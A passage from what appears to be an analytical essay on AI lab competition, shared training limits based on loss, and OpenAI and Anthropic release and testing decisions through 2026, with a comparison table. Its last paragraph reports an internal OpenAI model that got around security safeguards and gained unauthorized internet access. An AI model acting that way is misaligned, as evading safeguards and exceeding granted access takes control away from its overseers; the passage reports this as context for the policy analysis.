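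A limit shared by all companies slows the first one to reach it and lets the others catch up, much like the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Which company has to slow down first therefore depends on the measure used for the limit.

Kaplan objected that loss misses everything a model learns after pre-training. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a worse overall score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. He also argued that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, and that a limit on pre-training would push them to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He preferred to track several measures together, including tests of finished models and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

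The objection about GPT-4.5 and o3 is strong, but Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per piece. A simple limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the danger line than they are.

### Comparing the cases

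The table compares GPT-4 with the later models. Companies rarely publish when they finished training a model, so the last column uses the nearest available figure.

| Model and release | Size of lead | Belief about rivals | Known danger | Time from training to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About 11 points on MMLU | OpenAI knew little about Google's unreleased models | Helped with weapons and crime before safety training | About seven months |
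| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Little or none | Anthropic and Google were close | Medium, by OpenAI's rating | Unknown; at least ten weeks of outside tests, one week of framework tests |
| o3, April 2025 | Little or none | Google was close | Below OpenAI's "high" level | Almost four months after the first published results |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | None | Google was a serious threat | High in biology, with safeguards | Unknown; "many months" of work |
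| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026, and Fable 5, June 2026 | About 16 points on expert cyber tasks, for 23 days at most | Many rivals would catch up in 6 to 12 months | Could attack weakly defended networks by itself | At least ten weeks from the first press report to general release |

OpenAI spent less time testing its AI models after 2023, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for a leader whose rivals catch up. Lower danger can't explain the change, because OpenAI rated its later models as more dangerous. But automation, experience and smaller steps between models would have shortened the tests even if OpenAI had stayed ahead, and nobody outside the company can say by how much.

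The danger a model posed explains much of what Anthropic did in spring 2026. By 2 June it had Opus 4.8 on general sale but still restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic treated the two models differently in the same market because Mythos Preview was much better at breaking into computers.

The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions that April is harder to explain by who led the field or how dangerous the models were. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed about equally well on the institute's expert tasks, but OpenAI sold its model to the public and Anthropic did not. This suggests that the companies had different standards, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic's announcement came first, so defenders had a few weeks to prepare before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and the companies may have had different safeguards ready.

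Anthropic also kept its restriction for almost six weeks after its measured lead ended. The lead may have made it easier to start holding the model back, but the restriction most likely stayed in place because the company was worried about misuse and needed time to build its safeguards.

OpenAI slowed down in 2026, when it was not clearly ahead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI was well ahead when Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, but he had not yet seen any such reason to stop.
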